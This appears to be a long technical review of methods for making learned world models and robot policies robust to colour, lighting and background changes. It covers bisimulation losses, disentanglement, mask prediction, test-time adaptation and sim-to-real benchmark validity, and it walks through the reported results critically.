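Pretraining added 27 to 28 points in the FLUX.2 comparison and slots added 19 to 21 in this one, but the tasks and models differ too much to rank the two numbers. For planners, the Push-T results suggest that pretraining contributes more than object structure, whose benefit depends on having enough slots. No one in these studies trained slots on an encoder without pretraining, so it is unknown whether object structure alone would protect a planner from new colours.

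## Can a model be trained to ignore appearance?

Pretrained features and object slots can make a model less sensitive to colour, but neither method specifies that colour is irrelevant. Some researchers have tried to build this into training by grouping states that lead to the same future, giving each source of variation its own latent component, or predicting object masks instead of pixels. Each design has some good results, but a training objective can't determine by itself which changes are irrelevant. Much of that information comes from rewards, varied images, pretrained features or labels.

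### States with the same future

*Bisimulation* treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. A *bisimulation metric* turns this into a distance:

d(x, x′) = |r(x) − r(x′)| + γ W₁(P(· | x), P(· | x′))

Here r is the expected reward, P is the distribution of next states under a given policy, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W₁ uses d to measure that distance, so the definition of d is recursive.

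Suppose two Push-T frames show the same arrangement of objects, one on a white canvas and one on a red canvas, and the policy acts the same way in both. The rewards are equal, and the next two frames again differ only in canvas colour. If D is the largest value of d between any two such frames, then D is at most γD, which is possible only if D is zero. An encoder whose distances match d would therefore give both frames the same latent state. Because d depends on reward, it would still separate red blocks from blue ones if the task rewarded the agent only for pushing a red block.

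The assumption about the policy matters because a policy that turns left on white and right on red leads to different futures, so the metric keeps the colours apart. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original bisimulation metric, which doesn't depend on one policy, removes irrelevant differences completely but is hard to compute. Practical methods use versions tied to a policy, which can fail to remove these differences even when the policy is optimal.

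### JEPA-Bisim's loss, term by term

JEPA-Bisim adds a small trained network, h, on top of frozen DINOv2 features. It shrinks each of the 196 patch vectors from 384 numbers to 32, and the predictor T and the planner work with the result, w. Toso and colleagues train h and T together on a weighted sum of four terms:

- **Prediction:** ‖w_next − T(w, a)‖². This is the usual JEPA loss.
- **Bisimulation:** (‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)². For two recorded frames, the distance between their latent states should equal γ times the distance between their predicted next states.
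- **Variance:** a penalty when the latent states vary too little across a batch.
- **Covariance:** a penalty when different latent directions carry overlapping information.

Toso and colleagues leave out the reward term because a reward would tie the world model to one task. When they trained a reward predictor anyway, its loss soon fell to nearly zero, and they concluded that rewards added little in their maze.

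Without rewards, a collapsed encoder can minimise the first two terms. If h maps every image to the same point and T always returns that point, the prediction error is zero. The distance between any two latent states is also zero, as is the distance between their predicted successors, so the bisimulation term is zero. The planner then gives every plan the same score and has no basis for choosing between them.

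The exact reward-free metric itself treats all states as equivalent, at least if distances are bounded, so the problem is not only a loophole in the loss. The earlier argument about two recoloured copies applies to any two states. With no reward term, the largest distance D between any two states can be at most γD, so every distance must be zero. Toso and colleagues prove a bound on how much the planning cost can differ between two states, but they assume an encoder that closely matches this metric, and such an encoder would be almost completely collapsed.

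### What the variance penalty keeps

The variance penalty prevents collapse by setting a minimum spread. Its usual form applies to every latent coordinate. Toso and colleagues use principal components instead, which are the directions in which a batch of latent states varies, ordered from most to least. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and σ is the required standard deviation, the penalty is the average of

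max(0, σ − √λᵢ)²

over every direction except the first. (They also add a tiny constant to λᵢ for numerical stability.) With σ set to 1, a collapsed encoder pays 1, an encoder with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction pays 0.16, and one with at least 1 pays nothing.

The first direction is exempt because it mostly holds background and layout in DINOv2 features, and a minimum spread there could force the encoder to keep them. The method relies largely on this exemption to separate the background from the ball that moves through the maze, because the bisimulation term barely distinguishes them. If two scenes have different but constant backgrounds, their background codes stay a distance D apart from one step to the next. The bisimulation penalty is then (D − γD)², or 0.0001 D² if γ is 0.99. The penalty is similar for two scenes with the ball in different places, because they also stay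 about the same distance apart.

JEPA-Bisim relies on the assumption that the direction with the most variance is irrelevant to the task. If that direction encoded the position of a large block, the penalty would allow the encoder to discard the block's position.

Principal components of a batch are uncorrelated by definition, so the covariance term is always zero if the directions are recomputed for every batch, as the formula implies. The term can have an effect if the directions stay fixed while the encoder changes. This fits the described implementation, which runs a single analysis after an initial period with the ordinary penalty. In an example run, training switched to the new penalty after 50 epochs. The main maze scores come from models trained for 50 epochs, so it isn't clear how much the new penalty contributed to them.

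### The maze results and the 40%

In PointMaze, the planner steers a ball through a maze to a goal. All the models learned from 2,000 random trajectories, and each score below is the success rate over 50 episodes.

| Scene at test | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with domain randomisation | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| Slight change | 72 | 82 | 80 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 |
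| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 |
| Moving dots | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Comparing JEPA-Bisim with the domain-randomised model in the middle column, rather than with plain DINO-WM, tests whether bisimulation is better than varied training images. Toso and colleagues gave 40% of that model's training data new background colours or gradients, each fixed within a trajectory. The two models score about the same on the original background, the two milder changes and the moving dots. On the two large changes, JEPA-Bisim succeeds in 82 of 100 episodes and the domain-randomised model in 66, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors.

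Toso and colleagues report the 40% figure for the domain-randomisation baseline, but they don't state explicitly whether JEPA-Bisim trained on the same varied images. How to interpret the result depends on whether it did.

If the model saw varied backgrounds in training, then "zero-shot" means only that the particular test backgrounds were new. The model had already seen many changes of the same kind, and bisimulation helped it learn more from them. If it saw only the original background, the test is zero-shot in a much stronger sense, but the success is harder to explain, because the bisimulation term would never have had a background difference between frames to shrink. The principal-component penalty is only weak evidence that the training images varied. A background that never changes adds no variance between frames, but it could still add variance between patches of one frame.

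Pretraining also matters a lot. When Toso and colleagues trained the model without DINOv2 features, success fell from 68% on the original background to 26% after the large colour change. With features from iBOT, another pretrained network, success stayed between 70% and 74% in all six scenes. With SimDINOv2 features, it was just as steady but only about 40%. Bisimulation seems to help a planner ignore parts of good features, but it doesn't produce good features by itself.

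The Push-T results add little. In their comparison of JEPA-Bisim with DINO-WM, Toso and colleagues trained on only 1,000 samples, and one model succeeded 36% of the time in the unchanged scene and the other 48%. Both rates are far below DINO-WM's success rate on expert states with the full training set, so they leave little room for a further drop.

### Does the metric do the work?

Bisimulation methods usually combine several losses, so a good score doesn't show that the metric caused it. Luo and colleagues tested five methods of this type, along with two baselines, on simulated control tasks with added noise or distracting backgrounds. Besides reward, they measured how well each encoder ignored irrelevant differences:

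denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average latent distance between two observations of the same true state with different noise, and N is the average distance between two randomly chosen observations. The factor is 0.5 if P is 1 and N is 3, and it is 1 for a perfect encoder.

To isolate the metric's effect, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, while an ordinary agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next latent state. Adding the metric loss to that prediction loss helped only marginally. DeepMDP, a baseline that predicts rewards and next latent states without any metric, did about as well as the best metric method once they normalised its latent states. On one hard task, normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926.

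This is a good reason to doubt that the metric explains earlier successes, but it leaves the question open for colour. The isolated test used lists of numbers with random noise redrawn at every step. Latent prediction tends to discard such noise, but by the slow-feature argument it may keep a table colour that stays fixed throughout an episode.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with an objective called VIBES. The latent state must predict the reward, and it must predict the next latent state as accurately as a second network that sees the whole history of observations. If the second network does better, the latent state has lost information needed for the prediction.

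This objective penalises lost information but not extra information, so an encoder that retains every background also satisfies it, as Freed and colleagues acknowledge. In their design, the pressure to discard backgrounds comes from a bottleneck. The encoder outputs a fixed-length vector with a fixed amount of noise, which limits how much information the vector can hold. Their theory doesn't cover this bottleneck.

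Training a model to ignore appearance works well in practice. On six control tasks with background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera, VIBES averaged 701 when tested on new videos. An earlier bisimulation method, HRSSM, averaged 599, and DreamerV3 averaged 277. The same network as VIBES trained to reconstruct pixels averaged 417, so the training objective matters as well as the bottleneck. The training scenes also had distracting videos, so the test videos were new examples of a familiar kind of change.

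Freed and colleagues also looked at what the latent states encode. They trained robot-arm agents against 88 photographed indoor scenes and checked whether the nearest latent states to a given frame came from the same scene. For lifting a cube, 8% did with VIBES and 41% with DreamerV3, compared with about 1% for an encoder unaffected by the background. Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 on the task and VIBES 562, a difference that could be chance. A latent space organised by background evidently needn't hurt an agent that has trained on those backgrounds. (DreamerV3 also had about three times as many parameters, which may have left it enough room for both.)

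VIBES learns what matters from one reward function, so Freed and colleagues note that a new reward requires a new representation. This is a serious drawback for a planner like DINO-WM, whose main attraction is that it can plan for new goals without retraining.

### One component per source of variation

*Disentanglement* aims to give each source of variation its own latent component. One component might encode a cube's horizontal position and another the brightness of the room. The model can then keep information about appearance, as long as a change in appearance doesn't alter the components for position.

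ALDA, short for Associative Latent DisentAnglement, combines this with a memory of familiar values. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, introduced it for reinforcement learning. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, then applied it to robot arms and to imitation learning. It processes an image in four steps:

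1. The encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, 20 in the imitation version.
2. Each number zᵢ has its own list of familiar values, Vᵢ, also 20 long, which the model learns in training.
3. ALDA replaces zᵢ with a weighted average of those values, Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(−β|zᵢ − vⱼ|) vⱼ. The closest value gets the most weight, and a larger β makes the choice sharper.
4. The policy sees only the replaced numbers.

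Suppose one component records brightness and its familiar values are 0, 0.5 and 1. An unusually bright room gives 1.6. With β = 10, the value 1 gets 99.3% of the weight, and the output is 0.997. The policy then acts as if the room had the brightest familiar lighting. For a familiar image, this step changes almost nothing, because training keeps the encoder's outputs close to the stored values.

During training, a decoder also has to reconstruct the image from the replaced numbers, so those numbers must include the scene's appearance. Strong penalties on the network's weights encourage it to separate the sources of variation.

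ALDA's memory step can repair a component only if the others are right. If a new table colour also shifts the component for the cube's position from 0.2 to 0.7, it will replace 0.7 with the nearest familiar position. The policy then receives a description that looks normal but gives the wrong position for the cube.

### ALDA on a real arm

In simulation, ALDA's reinforcement learning version did best by wide margins in all the altered scenes of a cube-picking task. The changes included new cube colours, lighting and background photographs. The imitation version came second, and on a simpler pushing task it did about as well as Diffusion Policy, the standard method it builds on, which generates actions by removing noise from random ones. None of the comparisons included a method built around augmentation, such as SVEA, so they don't show that ALDA can replace varied training images.

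Batra and Sukhatme also trained three imitation policies on 200 demonstrations of a real arm picking up a red cube. They ran 20 trials in each condition. ACT is another imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions.

| Condition | ALDA with Diffusion Policy | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Overhead lights on | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Flashlight from the left | 70 | 0 | 55 |
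| Flashlight from the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flashlight from the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey cube | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra objects | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The equal scores in the first row make this a clean comparison. ALDA's advantage under the overhead lights is far too large to be chance. Its success with the grey cube is probably not chance either, but the robot still failed in 70% of those trials. The flashlight failures happened partly because the beam could hide the cube.

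In simulation, performance collapsed almost completely when the table was a new colour. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that the model never learned to separate the table's colour from the cube's, because the two hadn't varied independently in training, and that a change to one could therefore disturb the other. When they randomised the table colour during training, the collapse was less severe.

That remedy is ordinary domain randomisation, which ALDA was meant to make unnecessary. ALDA learns what to ignore from variation in its training images, so if the table is always the same colour, it cannot learn that table colour is a separate source of variation. This fits Batra and Sukhatme's own argument that data augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement, since both methods depend on showing the model what can change separately.

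### Predicting masks instead of pixels

A model that predicts future video frames has to predict a tablecloth's pattern along with the objects. Mask World Model, a world-action model, predicts *semantic masks* instead. These are images in which each relevant region, such as the gripper or a cup, has one fixed colour. Changing the tablecloth's pattern or the cup's colour therefore doesn't change the mask.

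Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Mask World Model*, train it in two stages:

1. The network receives four ordinary camera frames from each view and a written instruction, and learns to predict the masks that come next. RoboEngine, a separate segmentation tool, produces the correct masks for the recordings in advance.
2. A second network learns to produce actions from the first one's internal features. Both networks now train only on the error in the actions, with no mask loss.

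The model takes ordinary camera images as input, so the robot doesn't need RoboEngine after training. However, those images still contain texture, which is absent only from the target masks. If every demonstration uses the same tablecloth, the model can produce perfect masks by marking whatever doesn't look like that tablecloth, and this rule would fail on a new pattern. In the second stage, the model could also start using colour again if that helped it match the recorded actions.

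Lou and colleagues tested the model on a real arm with four tasks, such as pouring water into a bowl and putting a book on a shelf. They trained each policy on 50 demonstrations per task, then changed the tablecloth, light brightness or object colours. Each score covers 80 trials. GE-Act is the video-based policy that Yan and colleagues later made more robust to coloured light.

| Condition | GE-Act | π₀ | Mask World Model |
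|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 23.8 | 38.8 | 67.5 |
| New tablecloth | 3.8 | 13.8 | 27.5 |
| New brightness | 18.8 | 17.5 | 56.3 |
| New object colours | 15.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Average of the three changes | 12.5 | 19.2 | 42.1 |

Mask World Model clearly performs best in the altered scenes, but most of its lead comes from being better at the tasks before the scenes were altered. It keeps 62% of its original success rate, while π₀ keeps 49% and GE-Act 53%. If Mask World Model had kept only 49%, it would still have averaged about 33% success. So roughly 14 of the 23 percentage points between it and π₀ come from its higher original success rate, and 9 come from keeping more of it. Those 9 points are uncertain because the difference between 62% and 49% is only about one standard error.

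Mask World Model shows no consistent advantage on the individual changes either. With new object colours, it keeps 63% of its success and π₀ keeps 68%, even though masks remove object colour from the target. On the book task, new colours lower π₀'s success from 70% to 65% and Mask World Model's from 80% to 50%. A new tablecloth is the hardest change for all three policies, and Mask World Model loses well over half its success with it.

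Lou and colleagues also compared masks with pixels more directly, using the same type of model on ordinary LIBERO tasks. When the model generated future images and a second network worked out the actions from them, masks raised success from 67.5% to 81.0%. When the policy used the model's internal features instead, as the final system does, success was 91.9% with pixels and 91.8% with masks, according to their results table. (Their text gives 87.3% for pixels, which doesn't match the table's four scores.) Neither comparison changed the scene's appearance. Training the real-arm system once with masks and once with pixels, then testing both on new tablecloths, would show what the masks contribute.

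RoboEngine relies on labels to determine what to ignore. It marks the robot arm and the task-relevant objects, and treats everything else as background. This is usually the right choice for a book or a cup, but the masks leave out signals such as a stove light unless someone labels them.

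## Can a model correct itself once it is in the new scene?

The remedies so far are all applied before the robot sees the new scene. *Test-time adaptation* lets the model keep learning in that scene. After each action, the model compares its prediction with the next camera frame and updates itself before planning again. This needs no labels, rewards or demonstrations. It raises success on recoloured Push-T, but much of the gain has little to do with colour, and the robot must still take its first action using the uncorrected model.

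### One round of adaptation

AdaJEPA, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, adds a learning step to model predictive control:

1. The planner makes a plan of 25 simulator actions, and the agent carries out the first five.
2. The camera delivers a new frame. AdaJEPA stores the old frame, the actions and the new frame as one transition, in a buffer that holds the five most recent transitions.
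3. For each stored transition, the predictor f computes the next latent state, and the encoder E turns the new frame into the state that f should have predicted. The loss is the average squared difference over the N stored transitions:

   L_pred = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(E(oᵢ), aᵢ) − E(oᵢ₊₁)‖²

4. One gradient step reduces this loss. By default it changes only the last block of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder, at the learning rates used in training.
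5. The agent plans again with the updated model, up to 30 times per episode in the main tests.
6. When the episode ends, the model returns to its original weights and the buffer is emptied.

Step 3 treats the encoding of the new frame as a fixed target, so the gradient can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) avoids latent prediction because the encoder can collapse, giving every frame the same features. Its policies instead learn during use by inferring the action taken between two successive frames, which they couldn't do from constant features. AdaJEPA's fixed target doesn't rule out collapse, but taking only a few small steps before a reset makes it unlikely.

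The earlier example of a predictor, f(z, a) = 0.8z + a, shows what this loss can correct. If a new canvas colour adds 0.5 to every latent state, the predictor's output rises by only 0.4, so each prediction is 0.1 too low. If the updates can add a constant to the predictor, they will move that constant towards 0.1. Once it reaches 0.1, the predictions include the full 0.5 shift, which cancels in the comparison with the goal image if that image has the new colours too.

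### Is this still zero-shot?

AdaJEPA is not strictly zero-shot, because by its second plan it has already trained on frames from the new scene. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the term "zero-shot" to the requirement that an agent gets "zero practice shots" in the new setting.

The formal definition in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is looser. The score covers a whole episode and the system may adapt within it, so a model that resets after every episode arguably qualifies. But the survey also gives a practical reason to prefer fixed weights in high-stakes uses, where engineers would probably have to repeat their safety checks after each update.

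### What AdaJEPA gains on Push-T

Wang and colleagues trained a model on 16,000 Push-T trajectories in the standard colours, then tested it with blur, noise and darkness, and with the block, anchor or dot painted red. Adapting the model reduced its prediction error and improved planning, though only modestly when the block or anchor was red.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, ran similar tests with AdaJEPA's public code. The model is a JEPA trained so that its latent states follow straighter paths over time. The planner improves one plan by gradient descent instead of sampling many, and it replans up to 20 times. Each score covers five seeds of 50 episodes.

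| Push-T scene | Frozen model | AdaJEPA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.2 | 74.0 | 14.8 |
| Blur | 42.5 | 64.9 | 22.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 48.4 | 68.1 | 19.7 |
| Darkening | 42.1 | 48.3 | 6.2 |
| Hue shift | 35.0 | 45.7 | 10.7 |

AdaJEPA gains 14.8 points over the frozen model in the matched baseline (first row), where the scene is unchanged. It gains less under darkening and hue shifts, the two appearance shifts in the table. Darkening lowers the frozen model's score by 17 points and the adapted model's by 26.

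So AdaJEPA seems to be fixing a model that was already imperfect. In a more extreme example from Wang and colleagues, a model trained on only 1,000 trajectories with one block shape rose from 28.1% to 60.8% on that same shape.

The tests with red objects used the cross-entropy method and up to 30 replans. When AdaJEPA adapted both its predictor and its encoder, success with a red dot rose from 53.6% to 77.6%. With a red anchor or a red block, success averaged about 28%, slightly below the frozen model's 30%.

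### Why the red block stays hard

If the model relies on colour to tell the block from the anchor, adaptation would struggle to undo that, because the loss trains the model to match its own encoding of the new frame. If the encoder can't detect a red block, that encoding doesn't contain the block's position, and the predictor can learn to match it perfectly without giving the planner the position it needs. Adapting the encoder as well doesn't solve this, because the loss only measures whether predictions and encodings agree. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that adaptation may not close the gap when a scene requires features that were absent from training.

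The dot may be easier because it responds to every action, so every transition carries information about it. The block moves only when the dot hits it, so an agent that keeps missing the red block collects five transitions of a still block and learns almost nothing about it. No one has tested this explanation, but counting the contacts in failed episodes would be a simple way to start.

### Accurate about the wrong actions

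Mete and colleagues object to fitting the model only to the results of the agent's own actions. Suppose the planner is choosing between two plans. The model predicts that plan A will leave a cost of 4, which is about right. It predicts 9 for plan B, which would actually leave a cost of 1. The planner picks A, and the loss is close to zero because the prediction for A was accurate. Since the agent never tries B, it never collects the data that would reveal the model's error. Researchers in adaptive control have known about this problem since the 1970s.

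Their method, OpTTA (Optimistic Test-Time Adaptation, October 2026), adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_pred + α L_plan, where L_plan = (1/M) Σₘ Jₘ

Jₘ is the planning cost of candidate m, the distance between its predicted states and the goal. The M candidates are the 200 action sequences from the last round of the cross-entropy method. A planner normally lowers J by changing the actions, but here the actions stay fixed and the gradient changes the predictor so that it predicts the same actions will end closer to the goal.

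Without the first term, this would be wishful thinking. In the example, the observed transitions keep A's predicted cost near 4, but nothing keeps B's at 9, so it can fall until the planner tries B. If B works, the agent gets closer to the goal, and if it doesn't, the new transition corrects the model.

The weight α has to keep either term from swamping the other. At replanning step k, counting from 0, it is

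α = ρ √(k/30) · ‖∇L_pred‖ / (‖∇L_plan‖ + ε)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the adapted predictor weights, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ρ = 1, which Mete and colleagues used throughout, the planning term has no effect on the first update. It pulls about 71% as hard as the prediction term halfway through the episode and almost equally hard at the end. The encoder never receives this gradient, presumably because it could lower the cost by making every frame look like the goal.

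On the three red scenes, OpTTA gained an average of 17.1 points and AdaJEPA gained 2.7 when only the predictor was adapted. When the encoder was adapted too, OpTTA gained 16.8 points and AdaJEPA gained 6.4.

| Push-T scene | Frozen model | OpTTA, predictor only | OpTTA, predictor and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.4 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| Red dot | 53.6 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| Red anchor | 44.8 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
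| Red block | 16.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |

If all four rows come from the same trained model, as their labels suggest, OpTTA nearly removes the effect of a red dot. With both parts adapted, the drop in success shrinks from 15 points to 3. With a red anchor, success rises by about 17 points, but it rises by more in the unchanged scene, so the drop due to colour grows from 24 points to 29. Success with a red block barely changes, since optimism can lead an agent to try new pushes but can't teach the encoder to recognise a red block.

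Mete and colleagues also tested other tasks and models, under visual corruptions and changes of shape or physics. When only the predictor was adapted, OpTTA gained an average of 13.5 points across all eight shifted settings, and AdaJEPA gained 6.9. When the encoder was adapted too, the average gains across seven settings were 13.5 points for OpTTA and 7.5 for AdaJEPA.

Two further experiments help to interpret the gap. On a darkened Push-T scene, success was 76.0% with OpTTA and 44.7% with AdaJEPA. Reversing the sign of the planning term, which made the model slightly pessimistic, lowered success to 32.7%, so the direction of the bias matters. The choice of layer also matters, because when AdaJEPA updated the first block of the predictor instead of the last, it scored 68.7%, and OpTTA's lead fell from 31 points to 4. The recolouring tests used the last block for both methods, which may have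 put AdaJEPA at a disadvantage there too.

### When adaptation does harm

In TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. Mete and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on this task with seven visual corruptions, and both methods made the model perform worse.

| Success on TwoRoom | Frozen model | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, predictor adapted | 93.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
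| Corrupted, predictor adapted | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| Corrupted, predictor and encoder adapted | 61.0 | 57.1 | 58.4 |

The losses are small but spread across the corruptions. OpTTA scored below the frozen model on all seven when only the predictor was adapted. The largest loss was on blur, where AdaJEPA lost 9.3 points when the encoder was adapted too.

Mete and colleagues offer no explanation and call the dependence on the task an open question. The optimiser may contribute. AdaJEPA starts a fresh copy of Adam, a standard training algorithm, at every update. Adam scales each gradient by its own size, so its first step is about as large after a tiny error as after a big one, and it would keep changing a model that is already nearly right. The optimiser can't be the only cause, because adaptation did no harm on a reaching task where the frozen model already scored 98.4%.

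Hansen and colleagues saw a much larger failure in their 2020 work on policies, also in navigation. They trained agents to collect objects in a 3D maze and then changed its textures or lighting. Agents that adapted by inferring their own actions got worse in all four altered mazes, and under new lighting their score fell from 239 to −460. Agents that adapted by working out how an image had been rotated improved in all four, from −84 to 312 under new lighting. But inferring actions worked better for simulated bodies and a real robot arm. With a patterned cloth on the table, it raised the arm's success at pushing a cube from 64% to 88%, or six more successes in 25 trials. Hansen and colleagues chose the learning task for each setting by hand and left automating that choice to later work.

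A large prediction error can also mislead the update. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapt a robot policy that predicts a future camera image before it acts. If the real image differs from the prediction, the prediction may have been poor, or the arm may have moved badly. Only the first case gives useful information about the visual part of the model. Their method samples several actions at each step and learns only from steps where the samples agree.

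On LIBERO-Plus, this method did not improve performance on new backgrounds or lighting when the policy had trained only on ordinary scenes. When the policy had trained on altered scenes, it added 2.7 points on backgrounds and 4.6 on lighting. Adaptation seems to work better combined with varied training images than as a substitute for them.

### Acting before the correction arrives

AdaJEPA and OpTTA learn only from what the agent has already done, so the first plan in a new scene always comes from the uncorrected model. A bad push on Push-T usually wastes a few steps, but a robot that misjudges the position of a glass may not get a second attempt. According to the survey, even a system that keeps learning must perform reasonably well from the start to be safe to deploy.

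The benchmark scores mostly hide the mistakes a model makes before it corrects itself, since an episode counts as a success however many came first. Mete and colleagues came closer to measuring these by averaging the share of episodes solved by the time of each of the 30 replans, which rewards early success. On the red scenes, with only the predictor adapted, AdaJEPA scored 26.9 and the frozen model 27.4, so AdaJEPA's small gain in final success came late. OpTTA scored 36.4, so it solved tasks sooner, but it does this by steering the agent towards actions that adaptation has pushed the model to predict will work. Nobody has tried that on a real robot among breakable objects.

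A policy can sometimes correct itself before it moves. Many vision-language-action models predict a long run of actions, carry out the first part and discard the rest when they plan again. SALT, the method in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), uses those leftover actions. If the lights go out mid-task, the leftover actions come from a plan made while the robot could still see properly, so SALT trains the policy to produce the same actions from the dark image. It then computes a new plan before the arm moves again.

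Across four kinds of blur and fog, SALT raised SmolVLA's average success from 43.9% to 53.2%. On a real arm, SALT raised average task progress from 0.51 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1, when someone switched off the lights or covered a camera with mesh. Training SmolVLA on its own current predictions, by contrast, lowered its average success from 43.9% to 42.9%, so the benefit comes from the view before the change.

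SALT's main limitation is that it made almost no difference when the corruption was present from the first step. A robot that starts work in a repainted room, for example, has no earlier plan to fall back on.

Keeping what the model has learned would at least stop the robot from repeating its first mistakes in every episode. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared this with resetting the model after each episode, under changes in physics such as actions that push in a rotated direction. With the same number of updates, the model that kept its changes reached a best average task score of 0.729 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the one that reset reached 0.289.

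A new wall colour also lasts from one episode to the next, so the idea might help here too. But Zhang and colleagues changed only the physics and froze the encoder, and they say their method isn't designed for visual shifts. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models* found the opposite with new block shapes, where carrying fast updates over lowered success. Neither study shows what would happen with colour. Lasting changes could also worsen the model's performance in the original scene, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

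### The cost in computing time

Updating a few layers adds little time to planning. With LeWorldModel on Push-T, one round of planning took 118 milliseconds with the frozen model. When only the predictor adapted, it took 141 milliseconds with AdaJEPA and 163 with OpTTA.

DINO-WM is much slower because its latent states are much larger. A round took about 2.96 seconds with the model frozen, 2.97 with AdaJEPA and 5.23 with OpTTA, which runs all 200 candidates through the predictor again. Using only the 30 best candidates cut OpTTA's time to 3.30 seconds. This worked as well as using all 200 on Push-T, but lowered success on the reaching task from 75.3% to 70.7%.

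These figures understate how much timing matters on a moving robot. The arm has to wait while SALT updates the policy and computes a new plan. Park and colleagues run their updates while the robot moves, but an episode still takes about 1.3 times as long as without adaptation, or 1.7 times if the policy learns from every step.

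## What can benchmark tests show before a system is deployed?

A developer can't try a robot in every kitchen or warehouse where it might work, so much of the evidence about appearance shifts comes from simulators. Simulated tests have been fairly good at predicting which changes will hurt a policy most on a real robot, but they don't reliably predict its actual success rate. The studies that compare simulated with real robustness test policies rather than planners such as DINO-WM, so they are only indirect evidence about planners.

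### How the tests developed

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds new colours, video backgrounds and camera movement to the DeepMind Control tasks. Each change has a severity from 0 to 1, which for colour limits how far each red, green and blue value can move from the original. The best agents trained in ordinary scenes lost half their reward at a colour severity of 0.6. They also lost half when a new background was blended into the original at less than 10% strength. The suite recolours every object at once, so it can't show which object's colour mattered.

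Two years later, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) covered a much wider range of tasks in *RL-ViGen*, including driving, indoor navigation and control of a robot hand. They ran eight algorithms in one code base and found that none was best everywhere. But their driving levels change rain, road wetness and lighting together, so a low score can't be traced to any one of them. They also tested no real robots.

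*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) can vary 14 factors separately across 20 robot-arm tasks, including the colours of the object the robot handles, the object that receives it, the table and the light. But it has no setting for the size of a colour change, and each test has only 25 episodes.

### Real copies of simulated changes

Pumacay and colleagues also built four of the tasks in the real world, with 3D-printed objects, table mats and a colour-changing spotlight. They trained one copy of a policy called PerAct in simulation and another on five real demonstrations per task. They then tested both copies under every change, with 10 episodes in each of three runs.

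Agreement between the two sets of scores, measured by R² (the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for), was 0.614 overall, roughly a correlation of 0.78. It was highest for table colour, at 0.94. The colour of the handled object was in the lowest group, at 0.46 to 0.52, although changing it cut real success by 82.6%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the R² for each factor compares simulated and real scores across tasks. Suppose two tasks have success rates of 80% and 40%, both in simulation and on the real robot. A red table has no effect in simulation but halves the real rates to 40% and 20%. The simulated and real scores are still perfectly correlated, because the same task is easier in both settings, even though the simulator did not reproduce any of the red table's effect.

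The average scores provide a better comparison. For light colour, table colour and table texture, the simulated and real averages differed by less than 5 percentage points. But the two copies of PerAct had different training data, so the experiment shows that one design has similar weaknesses in simulation and in the real world. It doesn't show that a simulator can predict how a particular trained policy will behave.

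In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran the same policies, trained on real data, in simulation and on real robots. They used two versions of RT-1, a policy for Google's robots, to compare how much each change lowered performance in the two settings.

| New table surface | Average loss on the real robot | Average loss in simulation |
|---|---|---|
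| Solid colour | 4% | 2% |
| Pattern | 25% | 24% |

Li and colleagues also tested a prediction from simulation on a real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the appearance of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was less so. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

Simulated success rates are hard to interpret for a policy trained on real images, because simulated images already look different from its training images. In the same experiment, Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm texture, but it succeeded in 29.3% of episodes with a texture that Li and colleagues had matched to the real arm.

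### Digital copies, generated video and edited photographs

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the largest paired test in a physics simulator, with nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Real and simulated progress through the tasks was correlated under every kind of change, with p below 0.001. A p-value that low makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how closely the real and simulated results agree. If the pairs were spread evenly, there would be fewer than eight for each combination of policy, task and change, so the results are better evidence of the overall pattern than of what happens in any one combination.

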